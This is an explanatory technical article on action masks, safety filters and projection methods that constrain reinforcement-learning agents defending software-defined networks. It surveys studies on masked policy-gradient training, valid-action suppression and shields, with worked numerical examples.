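# Action masks and safety constraints for reinforcement learning in network security

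## Learned network defenders and the limits placed on them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually comes to favour actions that score well. Researchers have applied this method to defending computer networks, where the agent monitors traffic and responds to attacks by slowing, dropping or diverting some traffic, or by cutting off machines that an intruder controls. The established alternative is a set of hand-written response rules. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, objects that relying on domain experts to configure these rules is inefficient and invites errors.

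A learned defender changes a network that people are using, so a wrong action can disconnect legitimate users or overload the equipment that keeps traffic moving. *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (Apostu, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target at once. It identifies self-inflicted outages as the biggest practical concern for most automated responses. Designers therefore restrict what the agent may do, and they can apply the restriction in several places.

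### Software-defined networks

In a conventional network, every switch contains its own control logic, so changing the network's behaviour means reconfiguring many devices. A software-defined network (SDN) moves that logic into a central program, the SDN controller. The switches only forward packets, following rules the controller sends them. OpenFlow is a common protocol for sending these rules, and the Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification Version 1.3.5* (2015) describes how it works.

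Each switch holds one or more tables of rules. A rule contains a pattern to match (a source address, for instance), a priority, and instructions for the packets that match. The switch applies the highest-priority rule that fits an arriving packet. If no rule fits, the switch may drop the packet, pass it to another table, or send it to the SDN controller in a PacketIn message, depending on the table's configuration. The controller can reply with a FlowMod message, which adds, changes or deletes a rule, and the switch can then handle similar packets without consulting the controller. Rules may expire a fixed time after installation or after a period without a match. Switches can also have meters, which measure the rate of a group of packets and can discard the excess above a threshold.

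Software-defined networking (SDN) helps a defender a lot because one program can see the whole network and reconfigure it. But the same controller has to process both the PacketIn messages that unfamiliar traffic produces and the FlowMod messages that forceful defensive actions require. When requests arrive faster than the controller can serve them, a backlog builds up and new rules take effect late. A defender can therefore identify an attack correctly but make the congestion worse by responding with many new rules.

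### One defender and its six actions

Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, built a defender for networks of sensors and other connected devices. Each switch has its own agent, which observes nine quantities at every step, including the traffic rate, the length of the switch's queue, how full its rule table is, how widely the traffic's sources are spread, and how many PacketIn messages the switch has been sending. All of these come from ordinary counters, and the agent never inspects the contents of packets. It also can't directly observe conditions at the other switches.

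The agent then selects one of six actions. The last column of the table gives the weight that Jamshidi and colleagues chose for each action's dependence on the SDN controller in their model of the network.

| Action | Effect on the traffic | Dependence on the SDN controller |
|---|---|---|
| ALLOW | Forwards it without intervention | 0.00 |
| ALERT | Forwards it and records the suspicion | 0.05 |
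| MIRROR | Forwards it and sends a copy to a monitoring system | 0.15 |
| RATE_LIMIT | Caps its rate by installing a meter | 0.35 |
| DROP_FLOW | Discards matching packets by installing a rule | 0.65 |
| QUARANTINE | Redirects it to a restricted path or an inspection area | 0.90 |

The policy is the learned rule that turns an observation into a probability for each action. For example, during a sudden burst of traffic from unknown sources, it might give RATE_LIMIT a probability of 0.40, DROP_FLOW 0.30, MIRROR and QUARANTINE 0.10 each, and ALLOW and ALERT 0.05 each (these numbers are invented). The agent then samples its action from these probabilities.

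After the action comes the reward, a single number that scores the step. In this system it is a weighted sum of four parts:

$$R = w_{\text{sec}}\,g_{\text{sec}} + w_{\text{lat}}\,g_{\text{lat}} + w_{\text{ctrl}}\,g_{\text{ctrl}} + w_{\text{cost}}\,g_{\text{cost}}$$

The first part rewards correct responses to attacks. The other three penalise delay, load on the SDN controller, and operational overhead such as the bandwidth that mirroring uses. The weights $w$ set how much each part counts. If $w_{\text{sec}}$ is too high, the agent will block attacks even when doing so degrades the network. An episode is one run under a single traffic and attack scenario. It lasts for a fixed number of steps unless overload or a severe loss of service ends it early. Training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward over the episode, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

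Jamshidi and colleagues train their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO repeatedly runs the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more probable. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in a single update, often 20 per cent, so that one batch of experience does not ruin a working policy.

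### How learned defence of SDNs began

Early systems mostly throttled traffic. In one of the first that Apostu and colleagues describe, the agent chose a probability of dropping packets for each host and flow, and its designers already reported trouble finding a good reward function. *Reinforcement Learning for IoT Security* (2021), another survey, describes an earlier design that placed agents at separate routers and a later one that placed them centrally, in the SDN. The later agents set a maximum bandwidth for each host and lost reward whenever they let too much traffic reach the server.

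In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) gave the agent more drastic actions. Their network had 32 nodes and 48 links, with one critical server to protect and three nodes already compromised. The agent observed 80 bits showing which nodes the attacker had compromised and which links were on. It had 68 possible actions: it could isolate and patch any node, reconnect any node, migrate the server, or do nothing. Two agents, trained with different algorithms, both saved the server. One kept 21 nodes uncompromised and reachable from the server, and the other kept 20. Han and colleagues made the task easier by assuming a detector that caught 90 per cent of compromises and never raised a false alarm.

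That experiment ran on an emulated network, in which real network software runs on virtual machines. A simulator is further from practice because it only computes what a network would do. As recently as 2024, Hammar wrote that response systems with proofs of optimality had been validated only by analysis or in simulation, and built an emulation platform to bring testing closer to practice. Most evidence about learned defenders still comes from emulation or from simulators, such as the one used in the public contest CAGE Challenge 4. The six-action defender was tested in emulation, with its switches, devices, attackers and SDN controller all running on one workstation.

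### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

An invalid action is one that the system cannot carry out. Han and colleagues give examples from their network, such as isolating a node that the agent has already isolated or migrating a server to its current location. The OpenFlow specification makes packet dropping by meters optional, so the six-action agent's RATE_LIMIT action would be invalid on a switch that lacks this function.

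An unsafe action is one that the system can carry out but that causes harm. The system can apply QUARANTINE to a burst of legitimate sensor readings, for example, but the readings then fail to arrive. DROP_FLOW may be the right response to a flood on a quiet network but a mistake when the SDN controller is close to saturation. Even ALLOW is unsafe if the traffic is an attack.

An action mask lists the actions open to the policy at each step and gives all others probability zero. Masks first became common as a way of handling invalid actions in games. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the example of the video game Dota 2, which had 1,837,080 actions in one well-known formulation. Most are impossible at any given moment; a player cannot buy an item without enough gold, for example. In the small strategy game they used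 for their own tests, a random choice of unit was valid 12.5 per cent of the time on the smallest map and 0.34 per cent on the largest. Without a mask, an agent in that position spends most of its early training on moves that do nothing.

Network designers now also use masks to block unsafe actions, which is harder than blocking invalid ones. A game's rules and current state determine whether a move is valid, and masking an invalid move removes nothing of value. Whether an action is safe, however, depends on what happens after it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines an action as verified safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers at least one further verified safe action. The second condition rules out dead ends, where the network is still healthy but every remaining option does damage.

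Checking this takes a model of the system, and the model has to err on the side of caution. The actions that pass the check, $A_\varphi(s)$, therefore form a subset of those that really are safe in state $s$, which in turn form a subset of all actions:

$$A_\varphi(s) \subseteq A_{\text{safe}}(s) \subseteq A$$

Caution keeps the agent from taking some useful actions, which lie in the gap between the first two sets. The guarantee also fails if the model omits something that matters, and a complete model of a network would have to cover any traffic an attacker might send. Jamshidi and colleagues do not claim to have such a model. Their restrictions are thresholds on quantities such as the backlog, which they tested against sample attacks without formally proving safety.

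### Where a limit can sit

At each step of the six-action defender, the SDN controller first works through its pending requests. The agent then observes its switch, and the policy proposes an action. A check compares this action with the admissible set, the actions that the constraints permit at that step. The switch or the SDN controller executes the action that the check returns, the network moves to a new state, and the agent receives its reward.

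A designer can intervene at nearly every point of this loop. The gentlest intervention is to penalise harmful actions in the reward. A related method leaves the reward unchanged and makes the task a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises reward while keeping expected costs below set limits. Krasowski and colleagues class both methods as soft constraints. The agent learns from experience which actions do harm, so it will take some of them during training and is not guaranteed to avoid them all afterwards.

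Harder limits restrict the action itself. A mask removes inadmissible actions before the policy chooses. A safety filter checks the action after the policy chooses it, then passes it, replaces it with a fallback action, or adjusts it to the nearest permitted one. A shield is a mask or filter computed from a stated safety specification and a model of the system. The timing matters for learning as well as safety because, with a filter, the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose.

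The terms used in papers do not always match how the methods work. Jamshidi and colleagues call their admissible set an action mask, but their algorithm uses it as a safety filter, since the policy first samples from all six actions and a separate step then replaces any sampled action outside the set.

A single QUARANTINE action may be harmless when fifty in a row would be harmful, and a test applied to each step separately can miss the difference. A budget addresses this by capping the total cost of such actions over the episode. The SDN controller can also enforce limits at execution time, for instance by throttling how fast it installs new rules.

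### Two kinds of attacker

How well these limits hold depends on what the attacker can access. Jamshidi and colleagues assume a traffic-only adversary, who can send packets into the network and watch how it responds but cannot alter its software, its counters or the agent's training. Like any user, the attacker can measure round-trip times, lost packets and throughput, and see which machines are reachable, but cannot see the backlog, the policy's parameters or the current admissible set. The attacker can adapt during the attack and tries to cause as much disruption as possible without triggering containment. The test scenarios include attempts to saturate the SDN controller, slow campaigns that stay below fixed alarm thresholds, and traffic that imitates the bursts of a routine firmware update.

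Han and colleagues studied attackers who corrupted a defending agent's training data. Reversing the sign of up to 5 per cent of the rewards delayed learning, but the agent still found the best actions in the end. Falsifying observations did far more damage. When the attacker made one healthy node look compromised and one compromised node look healthy at each step, the average number of nodes saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for one agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the other. This attacker had full access to the model being trained and could choose any nodes to falsify. When the attacker could falsify only a few fixed nodes, the attack was weaker, but the agents still saved fewer than half as many nodes as they would have without it.

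Jamshidi and colleagues place tampering outside the scope of their defence and trust the switch's counters. Those counters are accurate if nobody tampers with the switch, but the attacker chose to send some of the traffic they count. If a rule forbids DROP_FLOW whenever PacketIn messages surge, an adversary who can only send traffic can still raise the PacketIn count.

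## How an action mask changes the policy and its training

### From scores to probabilities

A policy network first gives each action a score, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_a$ is the score of action $a$, and $m_a$ is 1 when the action is admissible and 0 when the mask blocks it, the masked policy is

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{m_a\,e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b\,e^{z_b}}$$

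When every $m_a$ is 1, this is the ordinary softmax. Programs usually get the same masked probabilities by changing the scores. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes the standard method, which sets the score of each blocked action to minus infinity before applying the softmax. A very large negative number also works.

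Suppose an agent at a switch sees suspicious traffic and gives its six actions the scores below (the numbers are invented). The SDN controller is close to saturation, so the mask blocks DROP_FLOW and QUARANTINE.

| Action | Score | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLOW | 1.0 | 14% | 28% |
| ALERT | 0.5 | 8% | 17% |
| MIRROR | 0.0 | 5% | 10% |
| RATE_LIMIT | 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
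| DROP_FLOW | 2.0 | 37% | 0% |
| QUARANTINE | 1.0 | 14% | 0% |

The four remaining actions had 49 per cent of the probability between them. The mask scales that total up to 100 per cent, which roughly doubles each action's probability and leaves their ratios unchanged. For example, RATE_LIMIT is 1.65 times as likely as ALLOW in both columns.

Blocking containment can therefore make doing nothing more likely. The agent limits, drops or quarantines the traffic 73 per cent of the time without the mask, but intervenes only 46 per cent of the time with it. The combined probability of the other three actions, which all forward the traffic in full, rises from 27 to 54 per cent. Although the agent preferred a forceful response, the softmax does not account for which remaining action is the closest substitute. A safety filter that replaced both blocked actions with RATE_LIMIT would raise the probability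 of that action to 73 per cent.

Training can correct the problem. If ALLOW leads to poor results when the SDN controller is busy, the agent will learn to score it lower in those conditions, but it has to encounter them during training with the mask in place. If an operator adds or tightens a mask afterwards, the policy redistributes the blocked actions' probability among the remaining actions according to their old scores.

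### Why the agent can still learn

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. These estimate how a small change to the network's parameters, $\theta$, would affect the expected total reward $J$, and then adjust the parameters in the direction that increases it:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,G_t\right]$$

Here $G_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting less. The formula requires that the agent sample its actions from $\pi_\theta$ and that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. A mask comes from outside the network, so it isn't obvious that the formula still applies.

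Huang and Ontañón proved that the policy gradient theorem still applies to the masked policy $\pi'$. In any given state, masking either leaves each action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is the softmax that follows, so $\pi'$ is differentiable too. This guarantees that training improves the masked policy, but if the mask blocks the right response, the agent will only learn the best of the remaining actions.

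The agent learns nothing directly about an action from experience gathered while that action is blocked. Suppose the agent in the example samples RATE_LIMIT and collects a total reward of 1. The update raises the score of RATE_LIMIT in proportion to $1-0.46=0.54$ and lowers the scores of the other admissible actions in proportion to their probabilities: 0.28 for ALLOW, 0.17 for ALERT and 0.10 for MIRROR. The gradient for the scores of DROP_FLOW and QUARANTINE is zero. Without the mask, the same experience would have lowered those two scores in proportion to 0.37 and 0.14.

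PPO needs one further precaution. It reuses each batch of experience for several updates, and at each one it compares the current policy with the policy that collected the batch:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi'_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi'_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Both probabilities in the ratio must use the mask that was in force when the agent acted. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), a paper on dividing goods fairly, explains that the two policies may put different total probability on the blocked actions, so a ratio of unmasked probabilities does not describe the policy that acted.

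The error can be large. Suppose that successes elsewhere in the batch raise the score of DROP_FLOW from 2.0 to 2.6 and leave the other scores unchanged. In the masked state, RATE_LIMIT still has a probability of 46 per cent, so the correct ratio is 1. The unmasked probabilities give a ratio of 0.77 because DROP_FLOW now takes a larger share, and 0.77 is outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. If RATE_LIMIT had turned out badly at that step, PPO would stop lowering its probability, even though its probability under the mask had not changed.

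The training program therefore has to store the mask alongside each action. If the admissible set depends on the network's backlog, the program can't recompute the mask later from current conditions, because the backlog changes from one step to the next. Jamshidi and colleagues don't have this problem because they use a safety filter, for which the unmasked ratio is correct. They do discard experience collected under earlier versions of their safety rules, because they treat a change of rules as a change of environment.

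### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Before 2020, the standard alternative to masking was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent tried an invalid action. Researchers had used masks in well-known game-playing systems but usually described them in only a few sentences. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods using PPO in their small strategy game, where a worker earns one point for harvesting a resource and another for returning it to base. They trained agents for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes and tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action. Their mask was incomplete because it ensured that the agent selected a valid unit and a valid target but did not prevent it from giving that unit an impossible instruction.

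The table gives the average score at the end of training over four runs. Huang and Ontañón counted the task as solved at 40.

| Map | Best result with a penalty | Mask | Mask for sampling only | Mask in training, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

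On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask. On the larger maps, no penalty worked, because agents without a mask rarely happened to perform the sequence that earns a point. With no penalty, the agent on the largest map selected an invalid unit at about 198 of its 200 steps. Agents given the heaviest penalty mostly learned to avoid invalid actions but not to harvest. Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1 per cent of the training time on every map, while unmasked agents took between 0.4 and 3.4 per cent.

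The "sampling only" column shows the results of the mistake described above, in which the agent acts under the mask but the update uses unmasked probabilities. The scores look good, and on the smallest map they are the best, because the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. However, the policy changed far more between updates than under correct masking. Learning also slowed as the maps grew. On the largest map, the agent needed 49 per cent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent for the correctly masked agent.

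These results only partly carry over to network defence. A defender with six actions per switch will find each of them quickly by chance, so it gains much less from a smaller search. The gain should be larger for a defender that chooses both an action and a target, because the number of combinations grows with the size of the network. But even a short list of actions can cause trouble if one of them is rarely useful.

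### How training without a mask suppresses valid actions

Huang and Ontañón showed that masked training is sound and that unmasked training can fail, but attributed the failure only to poor exploration. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identified a second cause. An unmasked agent learns to avoid an action in states where it is invalid, and the avoidance generalizes to states the agent has not reached yet, including those where the action is essential.

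In one example, an agent must walk along a corridor to a staircase and choose "descend" there to finish. The action does nothing anywhere else, so each update lowers its score while the agent is learning to walk along the corridor. The same network parameters produce the scores for every state, so the score falls at the staircase too. When the agent finally gets there, it almost never chooses "descend".

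An invalid action's score can fall without an explicit penalty. In Craftax, the survival game that Zabounidis and colleagues used for most of their tests, an invalid action earns no reward, but its score still falls if the agent's other choices earn more on average.

The theorem makes this precise for a simplified network. The network describes each state $s$ by a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, its features, and the score of action $a$ is a weighted sum of those features, $z_a(s)=\phi(s)^\top w_a$. Each action has its own weights $w_a$, but every state uses the same ones. Let $s^*$ be a state the agent has not visited, in which $a$ is valid, and suppose that $a$ is invalid in every state visited so far. If all $n$ actions start out equally likely, then after $T$ updates

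$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},\qquad K_T=\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}\eta\;\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $A_\tau(s,a)$ is the action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it is than the policy's average choice in that state. $K_T$ is the total amount the updates have lowered the score of $a$ at $s^*$. With six actions and $K_T=3$, for example, the probability falls from 17 per cent to at most 0.8 per cent.

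The proof has three steps. First, each update lowers $w_a$ in the direction of the visited states' features. Second, this also lowers the score at $s^*$ if the features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states. Third, the changes to all the scores in a state add up to zero, so the softmax's denominator cannot fall below its starting value, and a lower score therefore means a lower probability.

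The theorem requires the overlap in features and, as Zabounidis and colleagues state it, an invalid action that is worse than the best valid action in every visited state. The proof needs a stronger second condition, because the action's score falls only if the action is worse than the policy's average. If most of the alternatives do damage, an action that does nothing can be worse than the best choice but better than the average, and its score would then rise.

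The bound shrinks exponentially as $K_T$ grows, but $K_T$ need not grow steadily with training time. Each term in $K_T$ contains the action's current probability in the visited states, so the downward push on that probability weakens as the action becomes rarer there.

Many training programs add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. According to the theorem, the bonus guarantees a minimum probability, but that minimum can be extremely low. Two of the three networks in the experiments used a bonus coefficient of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99. With these settings and a largest possible reward of 1, the minimum is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is effectively zero. A stronger bonus would give more protection but slow down learning.

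The experiments give stronger grounds for concern than the theorem alone because they used deep networks that don't meet all of its assumptions. In Craftax, typically five to eight of the 43 actions are valid at any moment. "Descend" is valid only on a staircase, and only after the player has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of choosing "descend" when it was valid fell from 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 1 per cent for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed at roughly 50 per cent or higher. In a second game, the probability of choosing to open a door when next to a closed one also fell, from 9 per cent to below 0.1 per cent.

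Unmasked agents eventually recovered, so the main effect of leaving out the mask was slower training. After a billion steps of Craftax, the strongest type of network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent finished slightly ahead, by 19.2 to 18.9. In the door game, both agents reached the top score, the masked agent after 63 per cent of its training and the unmasked agent after 84 per cent.

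Zabounidis and colleagues tested only games, but containment actions in a network fit the same pattern. Most traffic is harmless, and quarantining it disrupts service for no benefit. An agent that trains mainly on ordinary traffic could learn to avoid QUARANTINE so thoroughly that it rarely tries it when a real attack begins. A mask prevents this learning only in states where it blocks QUARANTINE. If the mask allows the action during ordinary traffic but the action is harmful there, the agent will still learn to avoid it, and that avoidance can spread to states where an attack is under way.

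### A simulated ship under attack

Masking is now common advice in cyber defence. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) recommends that training environments mask invalid actions, because such actions waste training time and can produce undefined behaviour. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, measured the effect of masking in IPMSRL, which simulates part of a ship's machinery control system, mainly for propulsion and chilled water, during a cyber-attack.

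The agent receives intrusion alerts for the nodes of this system. At each step it either waits or chooses a node to contain, eradicate (remove the infection from) or recover. An episode ends in success when no infections remain, and in failure when the attacker has compromised every critical node. It also stops after 50 steps. Wilson and colleagues created three levels of difficulty:

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
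|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alert, per node and step | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of detecting an infected node, per step | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Longest alert delay, in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that a defensive action succeeds | 100% | 90% | 75% |

The delays are longest for the early stages of an attack, which are hardest to tell apart from normal use.

A cyber security expert helped to draw up five masking rules:

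- If a node has no alert, block containing and eradicating it.
- If a node is already contained, block containing it again.
- If a node is not contained, block eradicating and recovering it.
- If an action on a node is still in progress, block all actions on it.
- If a critical node is online, block recovering it.

Wilson and colleagues trained PPO agents for 2.5 million steps, with four runs for each method. They also tested curriculum learning, in which the agent starts with the easy setting and moves to harder ones as its progress levels off. For comparison, they wrote a fixed defender that follows standard incident-response practice and deals first with the nodes closest to critical equipment. The table gives the average reward per episode.

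| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| PPO with mask | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| PPO with curriculum | n/a | n/a | −0.569 |
| PPO with mask and curriculum | n/a | n/a | 0.137 |
| Fixed rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |

In the easy setting, the mask only made learning faster. The masked agent reached its best level in under 100,000 steps, while the unmasked agent took about a million. In the other two settings, the mask also improved the final result. Combining the mask with the curriculum worked better than using either alone, so the two helped in different ways. Still, the fixed rules beat every learned defender in the easy and medium settings. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the fixed rules fell behind in the hard setting because they included no way to tell which alerts were false.

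Most of the five rules remove actions that are pointless or impossible, such as containing a node twice. The first rule, however, will sometimes block a useful action, because an operator could contain a suspicious node before any alert, and in the hard setting an infected node goes undetected a quarter of the time at each step. The five rules together evidently did more good than harm, but Wilson and colleagues didn't test them separately, so their scores don't show what each contributed. They also caution that the simulator is still too abstract to represent a real ship's system.

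Removing possible actions can raise an agent's success rate on one task and lower it on another. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) used a mask in a driving simulator to stop an agent from changing its steering sharply between steps. On straight roads, the masked agent reached its goal in every test run, and the unmasked agent in half of them. On routes with one turn, the masked agent succeeded 25 per cent of the time, and the unmasked agent had the highest success rate of all the versions tested.

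### What happens when the mask is gone

A mask may be unavailable after training, either because the process that computes it fails or because it depends on information that only the simulator provides. Huang and Ontañón tested this by training agents with a mask and then evaluating them without it. Scores fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, the agent wasted about 150 of its 200 steps on invalid units. It still did far better than the agents trained with penalties, and Huang and Ontañón concluded that masked training produces useful behaviour even after the mask is removed.

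*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reported a less favourable result for shields. Its agents learned to play a two-player version of the video game Snake by deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly. Before each junction, a shield used a model of the game to calculate the risk that each available path would soon lead to a collision, and it blocked the paths that were too risky. Some shields also penalised the agent for every path they blocked, so that it could learn from dangers it never experienced. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each trained agent won.

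| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, strict limit | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, loose limit | 741 | 925 |

When a shield was active during play, the training method hardly mattered. Without one, the agent trained without a shield clearly performed best. It had learned to avoid collisions by colliding many times, while the shielded agents had never experienced the consequences of a bad choice. The penalties only partly made up for this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early, at the first step that might lead to trouble, which made it harder for the agent to connect them with the collision.

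In both studies, agents did worse once their protection was removed. The studies seem to conflict on whether training without it would have been better, because the answer depends on whether an unprotected agent can learn the task at all. Unprotected agents learned Snake but not the larger maps of the strategy game, so masked agents had almost no competition on those maps. On the smallest map, unmasked agents trained with a light penalty did learn the task. They scored 40, compared with 33.5 for masked agents whose mask had been removed, which matches the result in Snake. Mistakes are also more serious in Snake, where a collision loses the game, than in the strategy game, where an invalid move wastes a turn. A defender that loses its mask during an attack is closer to the Snake agent.

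Zabounidis and colleagues found that a masked agent learns little about the actions its mask blocks. In states where "descend" was invalid, the agent's network still gave that action a probability of 30 to 50 per cent before the mask was applied. Likewise, in the six-action example, if the mask is always on when the SDN controller is saturated during training, no experience from those states lowers the scores of DROP_FLOW and QUARANTINE. If the mask then fails in such a state, the agent will choose one of the two 51 per cent of the time, even though the controller has little capacity left to carry it out.

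Zabounidis and colleagues also report a much larger drop in score, from 45.6 to −0.9, when a masked agent in Craftax had to act without the true mask. That drop overstates the danger of losing the mask, because the test replaced the true mask with predicted ones and this agent had no trained predictor. It was probably acting under a bad mask, which can be worse than having none. Agents that learned during training to predict which actions were valid scored 43.2 with their own predictions.

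Another approach is to withdraw the mask gradually during training. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) describes a soft mask based on a teacher's recommendations. The mask multiplies the probability of every action the teacher does not recommend by a factor below 1. This factor rises to 1 as training proceeds, at which point the mask has no effect. The agent gets early guidance but also some experience of the other actions. This approach suits masks meant to speed up learning, but it is a poor fit for protecting a live network because a soft mask lets some dangerous actions through.

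Wilson and colleagues accept, as a drawback of hard masks, that the masking conditions used in training must also be present whenever the trained policy is in use. An operator who deploys such a defender has to keep the mask and its data sources running as reliably as the agent itself, and decide in advance what the switches should do if either one fails.

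## Replacing or adjusting an unsafe action after the policy has chosen

A safety filter checks only the action the agent has sampled and does not change the policy's probabilities. Jamshidi and colleagues test that action against limits on the SDN controller's backlog, the rate of new rules and meters, and the space left in the switch's rule table. The filter passes the action if it meets every limit and otherwise replaces it with one from the admissible set.

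The substitute can be a fixed fallback action or the admissible action nearest to the proposal. "Nearest" needs a definition here, because actions such as QUARANTINE and MIRROR don't lie on a natural scale. The designer therefore assigns a substitution cost $D(a',a)$ to executing $a'$ in place of $a$, and the filter picks the cheapest substitute in the admissible set $\mathcal M(o)$ for the current observation $o$:

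$$a^*=\arg\min_{a'\in\mathcal M(o)}D(a',a)$$

Jamshidi and colleagues suggest, for example, that RATE_LIMIT is a closer substitute for QUARANTINE than ALLOW is, because it still acts against the suspicious traffic.

In the earlier example, the agent sees suspicious traffic while the SDN controller is close to saturation, so DROP_FLOW and QUARANTINE are inadmissible. The table shows how often the switch executes each action under a mask and under two filters. One filter replaces an inadmissible action with one of the four admissible actions at random, and the other always replaces it with RATE_LIMIT.

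| Action | Policy's own probability | Mask | Filter with random substitute | Filter with RATE_LIMIT as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLOW | 14% | 28% | 26% | 14% |
| ALERT | 8% | 17% | 21% | 8% |
| MIRROR | 5% | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| RATE_LIMIT | 22% | 46% | 35% | 73% |
| DROP_FLOW | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| QUARANTINE | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When RATE_LIMIT replaces the unsafe actions, the agent intervenes as often as it would have under the policy's original choices, and the share of ALLOW stays at 14 per cent. Using a random substitute nearly doubles that share, as the mask does.

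This advantage depends on having a good substitute. When the backlog and the number of PacketIn messages are both high, the rules of Jamshidi and colleagues may block RATE_LIMIT too. The three remaining actions all forward the traffic in full, so no substitution cost can preserve a decision to contain it. A poor fallback may also do harm.

A filter can also need less computation than a mask. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a filter with a fixed fallback has to test only the proposed action, while a mask has to test every action. The difference is trivial for six actions but could matter for a defender that chooses among thousands of combinations of action and target.

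### Projecting traffic shares

Some network decisions are continuous quantities, such as the share of traffic to send over each link, and the constraints define a region of permitted values. If the policy proposes an action outside that region, projection replaces it with the nearest permitted action.

Suppose two offices each send 5 Mbit/s and share a private line with a capacity of 6 Mbit/s. Whatever they don't send over the line goes over the internet, which has ample room. The agent chooses the shares $x_1$ and $x_2$ that the offices send over the private line, so the constraint is $5x_1+5x_2\le 6$. For a single constraint of this form, $g\cdot x\le c$, the nearest permitted point is

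$$x^*=x-\frac{\max(0,\;g\cdot x-c)}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

If the agent proposes shares of 0.9 and 0.5, the line would have to carry 7 Mbit/s, 1 Mbit/s more than its capacity. With $g=(5,5)$ and $\lVert g\rVert^2=50$, the formula subtracts 0.1 from each share. The filter executes 0.8 and 0.4, which use exactly the line's capacity.

Projection always moves an unsafe proposal to the edge of the permitted region, so in this example any rise in traffic before the next decision would overload the line. Similarly, Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that actions on the edge often left few safe choices at the next step, and that small rounding errors could make the projected action unsafe.

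A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach the edge. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. In a simple version, the filter permits an action only if

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,h(s)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Let $h$ be the number of free places in a queue, for instance, and let $\alpha$ be 0.5 per second. With 80 places free, the queue may grow by up to 40 packets per second. With 10 free, it may grow by only 5, so it can approach its limit but not exceed it.

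If the action affects the rate of change linearly, this condition is a linear constraint and the filter can calculate the projection efficiently. The difficulty is finding a suitable $h$ and a model that predicts each action's effect on $h$ and sets bounds on outside disturbances.

A filter based on model predictive control avoids using $h$ by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a state known to be safe. It executes the first action and searches again at the next step. If it finds no new sequence, it continues with the previous one.

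Masks also exist for continuous actions. The simplest kind rescales the policy's full range to fit the permitted one. If an office may send at most 0.6 of its traffic over the line, a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.48, whereas projection would make it 0.6. This mask also changes proposals that were already safe, so 0.5 becomes 0.3, but different proposals always lead to different actions.
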